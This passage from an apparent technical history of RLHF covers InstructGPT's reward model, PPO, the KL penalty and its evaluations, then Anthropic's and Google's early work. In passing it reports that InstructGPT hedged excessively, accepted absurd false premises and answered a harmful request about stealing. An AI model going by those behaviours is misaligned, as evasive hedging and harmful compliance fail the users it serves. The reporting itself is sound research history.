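The comparisons also do not determine the overall level of the scores. As Rafailov and colleagues point out, adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change any predicted preference. So a score of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another doesn't show that the model did better on the first. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores by the same amount so that labelers' demonstrations averaged zero, but this doesn't make scores comparable across prompts.

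### From rankings to pairs

Earlier work, including *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, asked labelers to compare two answers at a time. Ranking several answers at once is much quicker. Ranking 4 answers gives 6 comparisons, and ranking 9 gives 36. A labeler would have to read 72 answers to get 36 comparisons from separate pairs. The 33,207 training prompts yielded between about 199,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before the researchers dropped ties.

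These comparisons overlap heavily. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, comparing A with C adds no new information. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. If a labeler ranks 9 answers, each answer appears in 8 pairs, so the model trained on the same answer up to 8 times in one epoch.

The researchers solved this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single item of training data. The reward model scores each answer once, the program computes the loss for every pair from those scores, and the model's parameters change after every 64 prompts. This also takes less computation, because the model processes 9 answers instead of 36 pairs. The reward model still overfitted quickly if it went through the data more than once, so they stopped after one epoch, whereas supervised fine-tuning had kept improving results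 for many epochs.

OpenAI used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model to train all three sizes of InstructGPT (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters). Reward models with 175 billion parameters sometimes reached a lower loss, but their training was less stable, and using them for reinforcement learning would have required far more computing power. In early experiments, the 6-billion-parameter model led to equally good policies. Mostly for historical reasons, OpenAI started its training from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public question-answering and reasoning datasets. Starting from plain GPT-3 or a supervised model gave similar results.

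The finished reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would. In a test that split the labelers into five groups and left one out of training, reward models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6 percent of those made by the left-out group. A model probably couldn't do much better, because the labelers themselves disagreed so often.

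These numbers apply to answers like the ones the reward model trained on, most of which came from supervised models. Developers can repeat the second and third stages, collecting new rankings of the latest policy's answers each time, but OpenAI did this only to a limited extent. Reinforcement learning could therefore move the policy toward kinds of answers that few labelers had ranked. The reward model also learns labelers' habits, whether or not those habits help the user. OpenAI instructed labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly why InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions.

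### Reinforcement learning with PPO

In the third stage, the program picks a customer's prompt, the policy generates one answer, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. Training ran for 256,000 episodes, or about eight answers to each prompt. Nobody supplies a correct answer. Lambert contrasts this scoring of whole responses with supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model one token at a time toward a specific text.

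The program subtracts from each score the KL penalty that Ziegler and colleagues used, $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$. Here $\pi$ is again the policy, but $\rho$ is now the 2-epoch supervised model that it started from. The penalty builds up token by token. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the penalty keeps the policy from settling on a single way of answering and keeps the answers close to those that the reward model scores reliably.

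The algorithm that adjusts the policy is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO makes tokens more likely if they led to a better result than expected and less likely if they led to a worse one. The expected result comes from another network, the value function, which predicts the final reward from the prompt and the answer so far. If the value function predicts 0.4 and the answer earns 1.0, the answer's tokens get positive credit on the whole. If the prediction falls sharply after a particular word, that word gets less credit or even negative credit. A token's credit is called its advantage, $A_t$.

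The value function also corrects for the arbitrary level of the scores. If all answers to one prompt score 5 points too high, the value function learns to predict 5 points more for that prompt, and the advantages stay the same. For every size of InstructGPT, the value function had 6 billion parameters and started as a copy of the reward model. It was a separate network from the policy, as in the summarization study, where the researchers found that training a shared network to predict rewards could damage the policy's language ability early in training.

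Generating answers is slow, so PPO makes several updates from each batch. InstructGPT wrote 512 answers at a time and split them into eight groups of 64, with one update for each group. By the eighth update, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers, and the advantages may no longer apply. PPO therefore removes the incentive to change any token's probability very much on the basis of a single batch. Let $u_t$ be the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. As *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) sets it out, PPO maximizes the average of

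$$\min\big(u_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(u_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio above $1+\epsilon$ with $1+\epsilon$ and any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ with $1-\epsilon$. InstructGPT used $\epsilon = 0.2$. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy generated the batch. PPO's objective stops increasing once the probability rises above 0.12 if the token's advantage is positive, or falls below 0.08 if the advantage is negative.

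Taking the minimum matters when an update has moved a token's probability in the wrong direction. If the probability of a good token has fallen from 0.10 to 0.05, its ratio is 0.5. The clipped ratio would stay at 0.8 and provide no signal to correct the mistake. The minimum is the unclipped version, so training can still raise the probability.

Clipping does not stop the policy from drifting far over many batches. A token whose probability rises by 20 percent with each batch can go from 1 in 1,000 to more than 1 in 2 in 35 batches, and InstructGPT trained on 500. The KL penalty is meant to limit the total drift by always comparing the policy with the original supervised model.

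### Mixing in pretraining text

Policies trained this way got worse at several standard language tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. Their remedy was to continue ordinary pretraining during reinforcement learning. With this addition, the full quantity that training maximizes is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

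The first average is over customers' prompts and the policy's own answers. The second is over texts $z$ from GPT-3's training data, and it is the pretraining loss with the sign reversed. The model therefore continued to imitate web pages and books while it was trained to give answers people approve of. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.02 and $\gamma$ to 27.8. They called models trained with the second term PPO-ptx and models trained without it PPO, and "InstructGPT" normally means PPO-ptx.

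A stronger KL penalty did not do the same job when the researchers tried it on the smallest model, using the original GPT-3 as the reference and raising $\beta$ as far as 2, a hundred times the usual value. Performance on the two tests they checked never fully recovered, and the reward dropped considerably. A $\gamma$ of 20 or more did restore performance on those tests. The difference is probably because the KL penalty covers only the answers the policy writes to customers' prompts. It doesn't directly limit changes in how the model handles other text, which can occur because the same parameters produce everything the model writes.

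The mix included eight times as many pretraining examples as reinforcement learning episodes, which doubled the training time. In preliminary experiments, using 32 times as many seemed to improve human ratings but took several times as long. The whole third stage still used far less computing than pretraining. For the largest model, it used 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second), compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

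### How far the policy moves from imitation

Without the pretraining term, one can work out exactly which policy the third stage is aiming for. The formula appeared earlier, in the comparison between imitation and reward, and its derivation is short. Take a single prompt and leave $x$ out of the notation. The task is to choose the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

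subject to the condition that they add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the standard device for a maximum under a condition. One adds $\lambda\big(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1\big)$ to the expression and sets the derivative for each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

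Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives $\rho(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$ times a factor that is the same for every answer. That factor must make the probabilities add up to one, so the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\rho(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \rho(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) rewrites the original expression as $\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$. The policy does not affect $\beta \log Z$, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only policy that maximizes the expression.

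The best policy's probability for each answer is the supervised model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, with the results rescaled to add up to one. If the supervised model gives two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1, those scores imply that people would choose the second answer 73 percent of the time.

| $\beta$ | Best policy's probability of the second answer | KL divergence from the supervised model |
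|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| 0.02 | almost exactly 1 | 1.20 |

With $\beta$ at 5, the policy still essentially imitates the demonstrators and usually gives the answer that people like less. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.2 makes it almost always give the answer they prefer, with hardly any influence from the demonstrators' habits.

A reward gap of 1 between two answers means that people favor the higher-scoring one by odds of 2.7 to 1. With $\beta$ at 1, the best policy multiplies the supervised model's odds of giving that answer rather than the other by the same factor. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, it multiplies them by that factor raised to the 50th power, so even very weak preferences have a large effect. If people choose one answer over another 52.5 percent of the time, the reward gap is 0.1, and the best policy makes the favored answer about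 148 times more likely relative to the other than it was in the supervised model.

The penalty is also weak on unusual answers. Suppose the supervised model is ten billion times less likely to write one answer than another. With $\beta$ at 0.02, the rare answer becomes equally likely if its reward is only 0.46 higher, which means the reward model predicts about a 61 percent chance that it would be preferred. Such a policy keeps little of the supervised model's relative probabilities for plausible and implausible answers, so the quality of its answers depends heavily on the reward model scoring them correctly.

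OpenAI nevertheless found that human ratings were best with $\beta$ at about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at both 0 and 2. At 2, the second answer in the example rises only from 30 to 41 percent. At 0, there is no penalty, so the best policy puts all the probability on whichever answer the reward model scores highest, however odd, as Korbak and Perez (2022) pointed out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They suggest treating the original model as a prior belief about what to write and the reward as evidence, so that the best policy under the penalty is the updated belief. On this view, the penalty is an essential part of the goal, and reinforcement learning is just one way to approach it. Rafailov and colleagues later rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, which is the basis of DPO.

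A real policy doesn't reach this optimum. It can only reinforce answers it happens to write, and InstructGPT's training ended after 256,000 of them. (Training the smallest model for longer didn't help.) The network may also be unable to represent the ideal mixture of answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this makes a small $\beta$ risky in a way the formula doesn't show. A network can easily learn to write the same good answer every time, but it is hard for it to learn to give many good answers in the right proportions. Training with a small $\beta$ therefore tends toward the single answer, although the formula would keep the good answers in the same proportions as the original model. The argument covers rewards that only mark answers right or wrong, and its prediction is qualitative, but the difficulty of learning the right proportions should also apply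 to graded rewards like InstructGPT's.

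## The InstructGPT experiment and what it showed

Ouyang and colleagues compared three sizes of InstructGPT (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters) with GPT-3 models of the same sizes. For the main test, they set aside 3,196 prompts from customers whose prompts were not used in training. Labelers compared several models' answers to the same prompts, and the researchers calculated how often labelers preferred each model's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, which had been fine-tuned only on demonstrations. They chose this model as the baseline because its performance was near the middle of the range.

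The main judges had also produced the training data, so they might have liked InstructGPT only because it had learned their particular tastes. To check this, OpenAI hired a second group of labelers through the same two companies. These labelers had not taken the screening test or produced any training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group.

### What labelers preferred

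Plain GPT-3 did worst. It improved a good deal with the introductory prompt that the researchers had written for it. The supervised models came next, and the models trained with reinforcement learning did best. Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning made little difference to labelers' preferences. For the largest InstructGPT model, the win rates were:

| Opponent, also with 175 billion parameters | How often labelers preferred InstructGPT |
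|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with the introductory prompt | 71% |
| Supervised model | 73% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the FLAN data | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the T0 data | 79% |

On these numbers alone, the supervised model looks no better than GPT-3 with a good prompt, although the paper ranks it higher. The margins of error, 2 points for the supervised model and 4 for prompted GPT-3, are large enough that either model could be the better one.

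The 85 percent figure combines the effects of demonstrations and reinforcement learning. The 73 percent figure comes closer to measuring reinforcement learning alone, but it isn't a clean test. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning started from a different supervised model than the one in this comparison. InstructGPT also benefited from rankings of answers to some 33,000 prompts, and the supervised model wasn't trained on those rankings. Labelers had written most of the supervised model's training prompts. The test prompts came from customers, as did most of the prompts used to train the reward model and all of those used in the reinforcement learning stage. A supervised model trained with as much human effort on customers' prompts might have closed part of the gap.

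The researchers did not run that comparison. They also left simpler uses of the rankings to future work, such as training the model to copy a selected subset of the answers. The paper doesn't report any correction for answer length, which explained about a third of the gain in the earlier summarization study. So the 73 percent shows that the second and third stages together improved the model considerably, but not that reinforcement learning was the best way to use the rankings.

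Both stages clearly helped, but the Bradley–Terry formula can divide the 85 percent between them only roughly. A win rate of 85 percent corresponds to a score gap of 1.73 and one of 73 percent to a gap of about 1, which would leave 0.7 for the demonstrations. However, the same formula overestimates another result in the paper. Labelers preferred the FLAN model to the supervised model only 30 percent of the time, so the formula predicts that they would prefer InstructGPT to the FLAN model 87 percent of the time, but they did so only 78 percent of the time.

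The comparison with FLAN and T0 is stronger evidence for the importance of the choice of examples than for that of reinforcement learning. Both models were trained on about 900,000 examples from public research datasets, and labelers rated them about as highly as GPT-3 with a good prompt. The supervised model was trained on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations, and labelers preferred it to either of them at least 70 percent of the time. More data of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped, since the reward model's scores for the model trained on FLAN data stopped rising after about 400,000 examples.

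Ouyang and colleagues offered two reasons. Research datasets concentrate on tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, while most customers wanted open-ended writing or ideas. It is also hard to make such datasets as varied as what real users type. Both reasons would favor any model trained on OpenAI's prompts, with or without reinforcement learning.

### The small model and the large one

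The paper's best-known finding is that labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. According to the paper, this held even when GPT-3 had the introductory prompt. The evidence is indirect, because the chart behind the claim compares both models with the 175-billion-parameter supervised model rather than with each other. The order is probably right, but the failed prediction for FLAN is a reason not to infer the size of the preference from such comparisons.

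The large model had no fine-tuning, while the small one was trained with demonstrations, rankings and reinforcement learning. The result therefore shows that training on human feedback can matter more than size, but not which part of the training mattered. Comparing the small InstructGPT with the large supervised model would be a harder test. Ouyang and colleagues don't claim that the small model beat the large supervised one. They would presumably have said so if it clearly had, since that would have been a much stronger result.

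The small model had not acquired the large one's abilities either. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, it got 55 percent right, compared with 78 percent for the large GPT-3. Its translations from French scored 26 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 39 for the large model's. On SQuADv2, a test of reading comprehension, it scored 45, compared with 64. All these scores come from prompts without worked examples, which should suit an instruction-following model best.

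*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) found an even larger difference on a task that consists entirely of following an instruction. The models had to remove offensive words from a sentence in line with written feedback. An InstructGPT model with about 1.3 billion parameters succeeded 2.5 percent of the time and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 38.5 percent. The largest InstructGPT model did no better than GPT-3, at 35.6 percent. (These were presumably the versions that OpenAI sold to customers, which it had trained slightly differently.)

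Labelers could prefer the answers of a much less capable model because an answer of modest quality is better than none. Many customers' prompts asked for a short story, an advertisement or a list of ideas. A small model can write something acceptable for these, while plain GPT-3 may return more prompts of the same kind, as it did with the moon landing. The finding is good evidence that GPT-3 without fine-tuning made a poor assistant, but much weaker evidence that a small model could replace a large one that had received the same training.

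### Prompts that suited InstructGPT

The test prompts came from users of earlier InstructGPT models, so they tended to be plain instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, and they ran a second test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself. Their illustrative examples of such prompts include a numbered list of baby names that breaks off after the second name, and the opening sentences of a story. The right response to these is to continue the text, which models learn to do in pretraining.

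The results did not change significantly on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, although InstructGPT did slightly worse at the larger model sizes. The researchers left prompted GPT-3 out of this test because the customers had already written these prompts with GPT-3 in mind.

This answers most of the objection that InstructGPT won only because GPT-3 failed to recognize instructions. But all the prompts came from the Playground, where people experiment, rather than from finished products. A developer selling a product built on GPT-3 would have revised the prompt until it worked, so GPT-3 probably had less of a disadvantage in such products than in this test. Also, labelers judged the answers instead of the customers who wrote the prompts, and they marked the customer's intention as unclear for about 8 percent of the test prompts.

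### Truthfulness

Labelers also checked answers to closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing a text, where the answer should use only information from the prompt. GPT-3 added other information in 41 percent of these answers and InstructGPT in 21 percent. These rates are averages over all three model sizes because there were too few such prompts to compare the sizes separately. Since the 41 percent is for GPT-3 without fine-tuning, the improvement may come from training on demonstrations, reinforcement learning or both.

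A rate of 21 percent is still high. One of the paper's sample prompts gives a recipe for stuffed zucchini and asks for a shopping list. A labeler had answered with the names of nine ingredients. InstructGPT began with an instruction to bake the dish at 350 degrees, then gave a list that included eight zucchini and a pound of ground beef. The recipe in the prompt gave no amount for either. (GPT-3 gave only the baking instruction.)

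The results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, are weaker than the paper first suggested. An automatic grader rated 25 percent of the largest GPT-3 model's answers as both true and informative, and 69 percent of InstructGPT's. But Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the test's creators, told the researchers that the grader exaggerated the gains. The paper therefore relies on human ratings and reports "small but significant improvements". The introduction to the original version nevertheless says that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues changed this to "more often" in the NeurIPS version.

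The smallest InstructGPT model was an exception. Human raters found it slightly less truthful and informative than the GPT-3 model of the same size, although the automatic grader had placed it well ahead, at 29 percent to 19. The version trained without pretraining text during reinforcement learning did not have this problem. The added web text may have taught the small model to repeat misconceptions people write online. Ouyang and colleagues warn in general that the pretraining mix can bring back undesirable behavior found in that text, but they don't apply the warning to this case.

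The researchers also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain. The models trained with reinforcement learning then tended to say little rather than make false statements, and GPT-3 was worse at this. This is useful, but a model that often declines to answer can score well on truth alone, so the raters counted informative answers separately.

### Toxicity and bias

To measure toxic language, the researchers had models complete 5,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset, and scored the completions with Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. They deliberately chose many openings that were toxic already, so the scores are higher than they would be in ordinary use. Some prompts also contained an instruction about tone. For the largest models, the average scores were:

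| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Be maximally biased and offensive | 0.29 | 0.40 |

Instructing GPT-3 to be respectful hardly changed its toxicity score, while InstructGPT's score rose or fell according to the instruction. By the paper's summary measure, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. Human ratings also showed that this advantage disappeared without that instruction. InstructGPT was easier to steer, and any gain in safety depended on the instructions users gave it.

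The supervised model was the least toxic in these ratings and would have looked best on toxicity alone. But labelers also liked its completions least and found them the worst fit for the prompts. The researchers suspected that it wrote very short or broken text.

For bias, the paper uses two sets of paired sentences, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. A typical pair is identical except that one sentence has "he" where the other has "she", or a different first name. The measure is the entropy of the model's choice between the two, with $p$ as the probability it gives to one of them:

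$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An even split gives the maximum of 1, and a 90-to-10 split gives 0.47. Without an instruction, InstructGPT scored almost exactly the same as GPT-3 on both sets. When the models were told to be respectful, InstructGPT's score on CrowS-Pairs fell from 0.41 to 0.24, a split of about 96 to 4, while GPT-3's fell only to 0.36.

By this measure, InstructGPT was more biased when instructed to be respectful. But entropy depends only on how strongly a model prefers one sentence over the other, so a model that always chose the less stereotyped sentence would score as badly as one that always chose the more stereotyped one. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in the choices and concluded that models given the instruction were simply more certain. The most cautious interpretation is that the training did not measurably reduce bias.

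### The alignment tax

Adding pretraining text to the reinforcement learning reduced the alignment tax. The table shows by how much for the largest models. Higher scores are better, and the prompts contain no worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | Reinforcement learning alone | With pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
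| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The mix more than recovered the loss on HellaSwag, but it recovered only about four fifths of the loss on SQuADv2, two thirds of the loss in translation, and very little of the loss on DROP. Most of the loss on DROP had already appeared in the supervised model, but that model translated nearly as well as GPT-3, so the loss in translation came mainly from reinforcement learning.

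Smaller models recovered less. On SQuADv2, the pretraining text made almost no difference at 1.3 or 6 billion parameters, and both models stayed well below GPT-3.

InstructGPT compared better with GPT-3 when the prompt contained worked examples. With them, the largest InstructGPT model matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 (69.9 to 69.8) and came close on DROP (33.3 to 35.3), though it still trailed by 3 points in translation. The two smaller models also recovered on SQuADv2. This suggests that some of the apparent loss came from the format of the answers. SQuADv2 and DROP score an answer by its word overlap with a short reference answer. If the reference is "25 to 44" and a model writes "The second largest group was 25 to 44", the correct answer earns little more than half marks. Worked examples show the model that a few words are enough. The paper doesn't test this explanation. Format also can't account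 for the whole loss, because the version without pretraining text remained far behind on both tests even with examples.

The fix may also weaken as training continues. When the researchers trained the smallest model with reinforcement learning for twice as long, its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP started above GPT-3's but later fell slightly below.

OpenAI told its customers that the mix "minimizes this alignment tax". This is a fair description of the overall test results, but customers who used GPT-3 to translate or to extract numbers from documents could still have found the new model worse.

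### What the model could and could not do

The researchers also tested InstructGPT on tasks that were rare in its training data. Although almost all the data was in English, the largest model wrote a story in French when given a French prompt asking for a story about a time-travelling frog. GPT-3 responded to the same prompt with several more story assignments. InstructGPT was also better than GPT-3 at explaining computer code, which was also rare in the training data. If following instructions carries over to new kinds of task in this way, developers don't need demonstrations of every task, which would be far too expensive to collect.

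But the evidence for this is thin. The researchers chose the prompts, though not the answers, to illustrate the behaviour, and they did not measure how often it occurred. InstructGPT answered the Swedish frog prompt with a story in English that kept the Swedish word for frog. Its explanation of the code wasn't quite right, and GPT-3 answered the same question correctly about half the time.

InstructGPT made several kinds of simple mistake. It sometimes accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it wrote that there were many theories, and that some experts believed eating a sock helps the brain return from its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training prompts contained too few false premises to teach the model to reject them. InstructGPT also performed worse when a request combined several conditions, such as a list of ten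 films from the 1930s set in France, or specified the exact number of sentences in a summary.

Excessive hedging is the mistake most closely tied to the training method. Asked what happens if one fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict this accurately. It listed the size, weight and density of the ball, the material of the pumpkin and the distance between them, and only then suggested that the pumpkin might break. The labelers' instruction to reward humility may have taught the reward model to favor cautious phrases in general. The sock answer has the same tone. It ends by noting that no hard scientific evidence supports the theories, which sounds careful and still leaves the absurd premise standing. (GPT-3's answers to both questions were worse. It described the pumpkin as a strong magnet.)

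The researchers thought InstructGPT's greatest limitation was perhaps that it usually did what users asked, even when the result could cause harm. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 had continued with other questions, including how to get away with murder, but InstructGPT answered. GPT-3's failure to follow instructions had been a crude protection against misuse, and the training removed it before OpenAI had a reliable way to make the model refuse. In its announcement, OpenAI called reliable refusal an open research problem and said it would meanwhile rely on reviewing applications, filtering content and monitoring for misuse.

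### Whose preferences the model learned

In *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, published in *Fortune*'s AI newsletter, Kahn (2022) reported OpenAI's claim that it had made significant progress on making AI systems do what humans want. The InstructGPT paper claims only to have aligned a model with a particular group of people for a particular use, and it doesn't argue that they were the right people to choose.

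The labelers had the most direct influence. They were paid contractors following OpenAI's instructions, so their rankings partly reflect what they thought their employer wanted. They agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, the rate expected if each labeler independently chose the majority's favorite 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's own researchers agreed with each other at the same rate in the summarization study. The held-out labelers, who had not been screened, agreed slightly more often, at 77 percent, so screening did not make the group more uniform.

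Labelers sometimes disagree out of carelessness, which averaging removes, and sometimes because they hold different values, in which case the average may represent nobody's view. Most sets of answers had only one judge, so it is rarely possible to tell from the data which kind of disagreement is involved. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of text that mainly affects a minority group, where one might want the judgements of labelers from that group to count for more, but the reward model has no way to do this.

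Customers had influence too, because they supplied the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI chose its customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, which biased the group toward the company's social circle. A customer's aims can also conflict with those of its users. The paper's example is a company that wants a model to keep people on its platform for as long as possible. Labelers saw only the prompt, so they couldn't tell where an answer would appear or whom it would affect.

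The experiment with held-out labelers helps only a little here, because the second group came from the same two companies. It shows that InstructGPT had not merely memorized the preferences of 40 people, but agreement among similar contractors reveals little about what teenagers, doctors or people who speak no English would prefer. Ouyang and colleagues thought it impossible to train one system that satisfies everyone, and suggested models that different groups could adapt to their own values. They added that choosing which groups to represent would still be hard, and that such models could affect people outside those groups.

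### Why the method appealed to a company

For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took 1.8 percent of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. This figure leaves out the labelers' work. Ouyang and colleagues say in the conference version that they don't report the labelers' pay or the total spent on it, so one can't calculate the full cost. They say that data collection and computing, including experimental runs, cost a fraction of what was spent to train GPT-3.

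For that money, OpenAI got a model that labelers preferred to its existing product 85 percent of the time on requests like those its customers made. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that human feedback had done more for helpfulness than a hundredfold increase in model size, and that spending more on feedback was, at the time, a better investment than training larger models. The first claim depends on the comparison between the small InstructGPT and plain GPT-3, so it is subject to that comparison's limits. The second is plausible even without that comparison, because the 175-billion-parameter model improved so much with so little computing.

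OpenAI suggested that the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found difficult to bring out through prompting alone, because it used too little computing and data, compared with pretraining, to teach the model much that was new. The results mostly fit this explanation. A good introductory prompt recovered a substantial part of the gain, and scores on tests of ability changed little or fell. On this account, the method depends on having a strong pretrained model, so a company without one could not get the same result with 2 percent of the computing used for pretraining.

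Keeping the alignment tax low mattered commercially as well as scientifically. If safety training made a model noticeably less capable, customers would have a reason to keep using a model without it, and competitors would have a reason to sell one. Ouyang and colleagues made this argument about future AI systems, but it already applied to their own product. InstructGPT kept most of GPT-3's abilities and was easier to use, so customers had reason to want it even if they didn't care about alignment. OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default on its paid service the day it announced them, though it trained these models with a slightly different method from the one in the paper.

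## Reward models at Anthropic, DeepMind and Google before ChatGPT

In the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Anthropic, DeepMind and Google also moved beyond imitation by training conversational systems on people's judgements of their answers. Anthropic was a young company whose staff included several of GPT-3's developers, and DeepMind was a London laboratory with the same parent company as Google. Anthropic and DeepMind used reinforcement learning, while Google used the judgements to filter and rank answers. None of these systems was on general release when ChatGPT appeared.

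### When comparisons beat imitation

Anthropic began with something much cheaper than human feedback. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wrote 14 imaginary conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and put them in front of whatever the user typed. They then trained the model to behave as if this prompt were always there, which they called context distillation. If $C$ is the prompt, $p_0$ the original model and $p_\theta$ the model in training, the loss is

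$$\text{loss} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(x \mid C),\; p_\theta(x)\big)$$

The new model learns to give any text $x$ the probabilities that the old one gave it after reading the prompt.

Prompting worked fairly well, but Askell and colleagues did not expect it to go far enough. A prompted model might only imitate a blend of its training text, and so never do better than that text. They also worried about honesty, because a model that imitates a candid expert may sound candid while falsely implying that it can book a flight. OpenAI made a similar objection to training on demonstrations a year later, when it announced ChatGPT.

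Human feedback is complicated and can be expensive, so Anthropic's researchers wanted to know when it was worth using. They fine-tuned models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on pairs of better and worse answers. They trained one version of each model to imitate the better answers and another as a preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model. They then compared how well the two versions picked out good answers, taking the imitation model's choice to be the answer with the higher average log probability per token.

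Preference models did much better than imitation learning on three datasets where answers vary by degree: the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's earlier study, HellaSwag, and a set of scenarios to rank by how pleasant they are. Their lead also tended to grow with model size. On six datasets where an answer is either right or wrong, such as whether a Python function passes its tests, the two methods performed about equally. Askell and colleagues explained that when quality varies by degree, a model trained by imitation must either train on only the few best examples or learn to copy mediocre ones as well.

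I would put less weight on the division between the two kinds of task than on the summaries. HellaSwag marks one answer to each question as correct, so it could have gone in the other group. A language model wrote all of its wrong answers, so a preference model could do better by learning to recognize machine-written text. On the Python test, the imitation-trained models were hard to beat because they had already trained on a lot of code. The paper also trained no policy against its preference models. It argued only that a model that can't recognize good answers will have trouble learning to write them.

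Its other main finding suggested a way to reduce the cost of collecting human comparisons. The researchers first trained preference models on millions of pairs made from public websites, such as more and less popular answers on Stack Exchange, or Wikipedia pages before and after an editor removed vandalism. This helped large models learn more from as few as 500 human comparisons, even when the subject was quite different. A company without OpenAI's stream of customer data could therefore still hope to train a useful reward model.

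### Google's LaMDA

In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) at Google described a model of up to 137 billion parameters pretrained on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text. They went beyond pretraining because larger models conversed better but improved much less on safety and on sticking to facts that a source could support.

To improve LaMDA's conversation, Google had crowdworkers hold 6,400 dialogues with it, totaling 121,000 turns, and had other workers mark whether each response was sensible, specific and interesting. They marked each quality separately because bland answers can score well on sensibleness. In an earlier Google study, a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70 percent on sensibleness, higher than some large dialogue models.

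Google fine-tuned LaMDA to predict these labels and a further set about safety. In use, the model writes several candidate responses, removes those it predicts people would call unsafe, and ranks the rest by predicted quality. The version without fine-tuning also picked the best of 16 candidates, but scored them by probability and length. Google thus ranked responses using a measure learned from people's judgments, but still used a model trained by imitation to write them. For facts, it relied on imitation alone, training LaMDA to copy how crowdworkers looked up claims with a search tool.

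Fine-tuning LaMDA improved all three measures over pretraining alone, although safety and factual support remained below the crowdworkers' level. LaMDA resembles OpenAI's best-of-n systems for summaries and web research, but its workers labeled each response separately instead of comparing two. In October 2022, Google scaled up instruction tuning in another model, Flan-PaLM, which used neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. The general public could not use LaMDA until Google built the chatbot Bard on it, after ChatGPT's release.

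### Anthropic's weekly updates

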